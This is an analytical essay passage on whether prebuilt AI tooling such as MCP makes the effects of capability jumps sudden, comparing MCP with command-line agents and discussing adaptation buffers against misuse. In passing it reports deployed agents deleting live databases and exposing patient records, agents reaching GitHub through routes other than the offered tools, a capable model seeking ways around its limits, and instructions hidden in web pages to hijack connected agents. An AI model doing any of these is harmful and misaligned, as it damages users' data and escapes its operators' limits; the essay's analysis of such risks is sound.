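Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project disputed the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), partly by arguing that people often start using AI without waiting for their institutions. A programmer or a doctor can use a chatbot long before their employer has written a policy. This is a good reply to the claim that institutions control all use, but it is weaker for actions such as issuing a refund from the company's account, which require access that only the institution can give.

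AI also differs from an electric motor in that it can help with the reorganisation. It can write a missing connector, test its replacement or review a colleague's code, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. If models become good enough at this work, a capability jump could shorten the stages that delay its effects. But companies still have to decide how far to trust an AI reviewer, which may miss the coding model's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones.

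Another objection is that some important effects do not require broad adoption. AI companies can use new models in their own research, where few outside institutions have to approve the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for average productivity across an economy. It applies less to the fastest few organisations, which may matter more than the average in AI research or cyberattacks.

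### Unused ability or weak demand?

Anthropic's term "deployment overhang" concerns autonomy, while OpenAI's broader term, "capability overhang," covers any ability users leave unused. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) tries to measure this overhang by the number of tokens models use to reason before they answer. Among people on the same $20 ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user. Among monthly users of ChatGPT's paid business version, 19% had also never used data analysis and 12% had never used search.

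This measure compares users with each other, so it doesn't show how much useful work the models could do for the median user. Someone who wants a recipe needs less reasoning than someone checking a contract, and neither is necessarily underusing the model. A long chain of reasoning can also end in a useless answer. OpenAI acknowledges the measure is imperfect but thinks it understates the overhang, partly because it leaves out the most advanced customers.

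In a passage that Willison quotes, Benedict Evans argues that ChatGPT has not changed the lives of people who use it a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. He suggests that talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them is a way to avoid admitting that the product lacks "clear product-market fit", a proven match with what customers want.

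If the delay comes from users needing time to learn, people who keep using the same model should find more uses for it. If it comes from weak demand, they will not, and neither faster connections nor training courses will help much. For programmers, the evidence favours OpenAI's view, because they have adopted agents heavily and the gains at He and colleagues' company grew with use. But Evans is talking about ordinary consumers, and OpenAI's numbers don't show which explanation is right for them. A better test would follow the same occasional users for a year and record whether they give the model harder tasks.

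Weak demand can also prevent the effect entirely. The 300-day example assumes that the retailer wants a model to settle disputes and will eventually use one. A shop with two disputes a month may sensibly never do so, and its case can't be measured as a delay in days.

### When stages overlap or disappear

A protocol speeds up the least cautious users most, because they skip most of the other stages. A hobbyist who approves every request, tests nothing and works alone waits only for release and connection. With the example's numbers, that takes 70 days, and a ready-made connection cuts it to 10, a saving of 86%. The same connection saved the retailer 20% when its stages ran in sequence and 4% when two of them overlapped.

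A company can also shorten the delay without becoming careless. Before a model comes out, it can prepare test cases, agree on what result would justify a higher refund limit, and decide who will handle appeals. These preparations cost money and may be wasted if the model is disappointing. If they succeed, much of the work is done before the release.

In other cases, a stage disappears because nobody does it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. About two-thirds of these came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and projects approved changes from contributors with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. The pattern was the reverse for code written by people alone. Some contributors surely checked their own work, and "closed"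 need not mean accepted. But when a project merges such code without reading it, mistakes reach users as quickly as improvements.

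## Do tools built in advance make the effects of a capability jump more sudden?

Tools built in advance can make the effects of a capability jump more sudden, mainly where people have connected the tools but the current model can't yet use them fully. Where a weaker model already does useful work with the same tools, some of the change has happened early, so the next step is smaller.

### The infrastructure overhang argument

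An infrastructure overhang exists when tools, connections and permissions are in place before any model can make full use of them. The argument that it leads to sudden effects has four premises:

1. To act in the world, an agent needs both a capable model and tools.
2. People put the tools in place first.
3. A new model gets those tools without further work.
4. The other delays are short.

If all four are true, a capability jump affects many users soon after release and at about the same time.

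Suppose the retailer has to recall a faulty lamp. For each customer, someone must find the order, check the stock of replacements, book a courier, refund the postage, correct the accounts and send an email. The retailer's assistant is connected to a separate system for each of these six steps. Its current model handles four of the systems correctly 99% of the time, but the courier and accounting systems only 70% of the time. If mistakes are independent, it completes 0.99⁴ × 0.7² ≈ 47% of cases correctly, so the manager doesn't delegate the job. The next model handles all six systems correctly 99% of the time and completes 0.99⁶ ≈ 94% of cases correctly, so the job may now be worth delegating even though the tools haven't changed.

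If 1,000 retailers had the same model and the same six connections, they could all start delegating recalls in the same week. If they first had to connect the courier and accounting systems, and finished at different times over 200 days, about five would start each day. The total change would be the same, but couriers, customers and regulators would have much longer to notice it and respond.

### How well the premises hold

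Stein separates an agent's autonomy from the complexity of the goals it can pursue and from its action space, the set of actions it can take. The model largely determines how complex the goals can be, and the tools determine the action space. Autonomy depends on how people configure the agent, so even a capable model with tools can't act on its own if the host asks for approval at every step. A model can also have effects without tools, by giving instructions that a person then follows or by persuading someone to change their mind. The first premise therefore applies to actions that agents carry out themselves, especially in large numbers.

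Whether the right tools are already in place depends on how general they are. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT requests, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for accounts, stock and orders. The researchers work at ServiceNow. One set of agents used ready-made MCP servers. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, but the agents completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks on that platform, depending on the model. One agent that had to order an iPad Pro found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it created a support ticket instead.

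A much better model using that server would probably meet the same obstacle. The ERPNext server had only seven tools, but they could create, read, change or delete almost any kind of record, and the agents completed more than half of the tasks there. In a further test, a single tool that could send any request to a platform's programming interface, which other software uses to communicate with it, recovered most of the success that the MCP agents had lost. General tools therefore create a larger overhang than specialised ones, because nobody has to foresee what later models will be able to do.

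Permissions can still make the second premise false. If the retailer gave the current model read-only access to the accounting system, the next model can't correct the accounts either.

The third premise holds well for hosts that already have their connections, and a new model may inherit notes from earlier agents as well as tools. Bechard and colleagues let one set of agents keep notes on what they learned. On ServiceNow, this reduced the average cost of a task from $0.78 to $0.44. On ERPNext, the notes recorded traps, such as a setting called `so_required` that allowed invoices without sales orders when it was switched on. If an operator keeps such notes when replacing a model, the new model doesn't have to rediscover the traps.

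The fourth premise is false for most organisations, which need months to test a model and change how they work. The effect is gradual because these delays differ between users. If every retailer needed exactly 300 days, the change would come late but still all at once.

A standard deviation measures how much they differ. When the delays at separate stages are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up. Suppose connection times vary between retailers with a standard deviation of 30 days, and all the other stages together with one of 60 days. The total delay then has a standard deviation of

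√(30² + 60²) ≈ 67 days

If every retailer connects its systems in advance, this falls by about 11%, to 60 days. Ready-made connections would make the change only slightly more sudden among these retailers, but they would remove most of the variation among hobbyists who skip the other stages.

### Earlier effects from weaker models

The retailer has no reason to wait for a better model before using its four working connections. Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to handle one customer's recall by hand, and 10 minutes if the current model does the four parts it is good at. With the next model, the employee only checks the result, which takes 2 minutes. The current model already saves 20 minutes, so the next one saves only 8 more. If the retailer had connected nothing until the next model arrived, it would save all 28 minutes at once, so building the tools early makes the jump smaller in this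 case.

Counting cases per hour gives a different result. The employee can handle 2 cases an hour by hand, 6 with the current model and 30 with the next one, so most of the increase comes with the next model, when almost no human work remains. The minutes saved matter more to a retailer with a fixed number of faulty lamps, but someone who wants to run as many frauds as possible cares more about the number of cases. For that person, early use of weaker models smooths the change much less.

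Weaker models also cause accidents with the tools they already have. Stein cites deployed agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because they had tools for those actions. A company that hears of the deleted databases can remove its own agent's permission to delete data, and that limit will also apply to every later model.

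Such accidents are less useful as warnings about failures that only a stronger model could cause. Seeing a clumsy model delete the wrong table doesn't show people how a much more capable one might search for a way around its limits. People also learn little from early accidents if they don't hear about them or decide that the convenience is worth the risk.

### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

A well-known forecast of a sudden step assumes instead that integration is slow. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected chatbots to develop into a "drop-in remote worker". Such an agent could join a company, read its internal documents, use its software as an employee does and work alone on projects for weeks.

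Aschenbrenner expected a "sonic boom" in commercial use along the way. Companies would need "tons of schlep", or tedious work, to get value from the models in between, while the remote worker would be far easier to integrate. So he thought it plausible that the remote worker would arrive before companies had made full use of its predecessors, in which case "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous".

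By this reasoning, easier integration should make the jump smaller. Suppose the intermediate models could produce 40 units of value if companies integrated them fully, and the remote worker could produce 100. If slow integration limits the intermediate models to 10 units, the jump is 90. If ready-made tools raise that to 30, the jump is 70. However, protocols remove only part of the tedious work. Aschenbrenner had in mind both building infrastructure and changing workflows, and MCP does little to help companies change their workflows.

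The infrastructure argument implies that software developers should feel a capability jump first, because they have the most tools. Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies that the largest change should come in fields that have used earlier models least, such as much of law and medicine. Both could be right, because programmers might get a quick improvement on top of the gains they already have, while a law firm gets a larger one later.

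The arguments conflict over companies that have already connected their systems. A company that uses those connections heavily has less to gain from the next model, while one that connected everything but uses little of it could see a larger and faster change. Counts of tools or connections can't distinguish the two, so a forecaster would need to know how much work agents do through each connection.

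### Would anything change without MCP?

During 2026, many developers argued that agents hardly need MCP. An agent that runs programs by typing commands on a command line can open a pull request on GitHub with `gh pr create`. It usually needs no description of this command, because the model's training data contained plenty of examples, so it doesn't use tokens on long tool descriptions. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found published estimates that MCP used 3 to 35 times as many tokens as the command line, but none of these estimates were based on tests that others could repeat.

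At first sight, the ServiceNow researchers' results are a clear win for the command line:

| Tasks completed on the three platforms | Ready-made MCP tools | Browser | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |

But the browser agents also used MCP, through Microsoft's Playwright server, so the protocol itself can't explain the low scores in the first column. The agents in that column, which used ready-made tools, lacked ones suited to the tasks. They were also the cheapest to run. With Opus 4.6, their average cost per task was $0.58, compared with $1.22 for agents using the command line and $3.97 for those using the browser.

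A fairer comparison gives agents the same operations as MCP tools and as commands. Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) did this at Scale AI in *MCP vs. CLI*, generating a command from each MCP tool. Their 50 tasks usually needed 50 to 100 tool calls each. On tasks with large amounts of data, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.7% of the time with commands and 8.5% with MCP. On tasks with less data, it did better with MCP, succeeding 11.8% of the time compared with 7.3% with commands. The interface made little difference to success with the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

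The researchers attribute this to fewer mistakes in using tools. With reasoning off and MCP tools, GPT-5.4 failed 36% of the grading criteria because of badly constructed queries. Switching to commands reduced that share to 23%. Turning reasoning on while keeping MCP reduced it to 16%, which left fewer mistakes for a different interface to prevent.

Smaller models' performance still depends on the interface. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) also offered the same actions as commands and through MCP, mostly to smaller models, in three simulated environments. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, scored 56.7 on household tasks with commands and 20.1 with MCP. In a simulated online shop, it scored slightly higher with MCP (64.4) than with commands (59.5).

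Cost comparisons are inconsistent too. Hou and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 cost $18.90 per solved task with MCP and $25.10 with commands, while GPT-5.5 cost $25.20 with MCP and $12.80 with commands. The harnesses seem to explain the reversal. Opus's harness saved long MCP results in files, while GPT-5.5's sent them to the model again with later calls.

Alier Forment and colleagues also found that the harness mattered more than the interface. They had agents carry out the same six operations on GitHub using seven harnesses and five models. In direct comparisons, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Among runs that used only the command line, the harness that used the most tokens used 28 times as many as the one that used the fewest. The two harnesses that can't use MCP completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment.

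Some other evidence comes from companies with a stake in the result. Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI* reports a test by Smithery, the MCP server directory, in which MCP succeeded 91.7% of the time on GitHub and the command line 83.3%. Opinions also went out of date quickly. In Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?*, a developer at the software monitoring company describes replacing every MCP server with command-line tools, then finding five months later that there was no longer much difference between the two.

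Agents don't need MCP to reach a service like GitHub, which has a good command-line program, and the choice of interface matters less for the strongest models. A developer quoted in Willison (2026) says that in January only expensive models such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 could use raw programming interfaces reliably, while small, cheap models needed a command-line tool. Agents can also write missing connectors, and AI already helps with most new MCP servers.

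This weakens the claim that MCP makes the effects of a capability jump more sudden, but it strengthens the broader argument that infrastructure built in advance does. If a new model can work with ordinary programs, websites and programming interfaces, that infrastructure includes much of the software companies already use, which would still be there without MCP.

### What the protocol still adds

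An agent needs credentials whichever interface it uses. In a preliminary experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues connected GitHub's MCP server but left other ways of reaching GitHub available. Only six of 21 runs used the MCP tools exclusively, and in four the agent sent requests directly to GitHub's API. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference. After the researchers removed the credentials for the other routes, the agents in the command-line runs all used only the command line.

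MCP can make it easier to grant limited access. As *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) points out, by default a command-line program lets an agent do everything the program can do, while an MCP server offers only the operations its developer has declared. A retailer could offer a tool for refunds without offering one for deleting customer accounts. This protection works only if the agent has no other route to the system, but it gives cautious organisations a reason to allow access at all, and that permission can stay in place for the next model.

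The protocol also reaches people like Marta, who would never use a command line. Gospodarczyk argues that command-line tools suit one person working on their own computer, and that their advantage shrinks when an application has many users or runs remotely.

Tool descriptions and error messages help most with unfamiliar services. In Gospodarczyk's example, an agent tries to send an email campaign through Resend's API and gets an error about a missing audience ID. The user then has to look up the ID. In the MCP version, the error message includes the name of the tool that lists audiences, so the agent can find the ID and send the campaign itself.

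MCP therefore probably adds little to what a skilled programmer's agent can reach. It has a larger effect on how many other people have already connected accounts and granted standing permissions when a new model arrives. If millions of people like Marta get that model in the same week, their agents can all change at once, although each agent controls only a few accounts.

### Adaptation buffers

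A sudden change leaves less time to prepare for capabilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that training the best model of the day is becoming more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability is becoming cheaper. Work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Permanently restricting a given ability would therefore require ever more intrusive controls. Toner recommends using the time before an ability spreads to strengthen defences, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security,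 screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) share this general aim, which they describe as reducing the harm expected from an ability once it has spread to a given extent.

Shared tools can shorten the time it takes someone to put an open-weight model to use once it catches up with a restricted one. They don't change when it catches up, because they don't make it cheaper to train or copy a model. Suppose an open-weight model takes four months to catch up, as in the May 2026 estimate, and attackers then need two months to connect it to the tools for an attack. Defenders have six months, or four if the attackers already run those tools with an older model. The two months is only an illustration, and a skilled group might need a few days.

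A new tool could also end a buffer without a new model. Toner warns that someone might develop a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A better harness or a new set of security tools could have this effect. With a shared standard, anyone running a compatible host could add those tools quickly.

Toner proposes lengthening a buffer by delaying wide availability for a limited time and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Shared tools can help with forecasting, because a laboratory or government tester can connect an unreleased model to copies of the tools customers use and see what it does with them. Such tests give a better idea of what will happen on the first day after release than a written exam does, as long as they include the tools an attacker would choose.

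Even if the buffer stays the same length, more damage is possible when it ends. As people connect agents to payments, mailboxes and company records, an attacker with a stronger model has more systems to exploit. A widely available model better at hiding instructions in web pages and emails could also threaten many connected agents at once.

Defenders can use shared tools too, for instance to have the best available model search their own systems for weaknesses. But a power company, unlike an attacker, has to approve and test that model first. Shared tools therefore probably shorten the useful part of the buffer somewhat, and more for amateurs than for experts. The larger stakes seem to matter more than the shorter buffer.

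Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always be fast enough. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or the necessary defences might take too long to build. The proposal is also meant for people who misuse AI, not for AI systems that escape human control, for which societies have no comparable experience.

### Where the argument is strongest

The infrastructure argument is strongest for individuals and small groups who already use general tools and don't need anyone else's permission. A programmer with a command line, valid credentials and automated tests can give a new model harder work on its first day and quickly see whether it succeeds. Like the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, criminals need no official approval.

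The argument that tools built in advance make the effects of a capability jump more sudden is weakest for hospitals, banks and other organisations where connecting a model to tools is a small part of the delay. It also applies little to work in fields with few suitable tools, or to jobs that current models already do well through the same connections.

Mistakes are a partial exception, because they can take effect before an organisation changes how it works. Stein notes that many agents run on the same few models, so one flawed update could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure at the same time. For example, agents at different banks might all begin withdrawing money at once. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. A bank can reduce its own exposure by keeping its current model version until it has tested the update.
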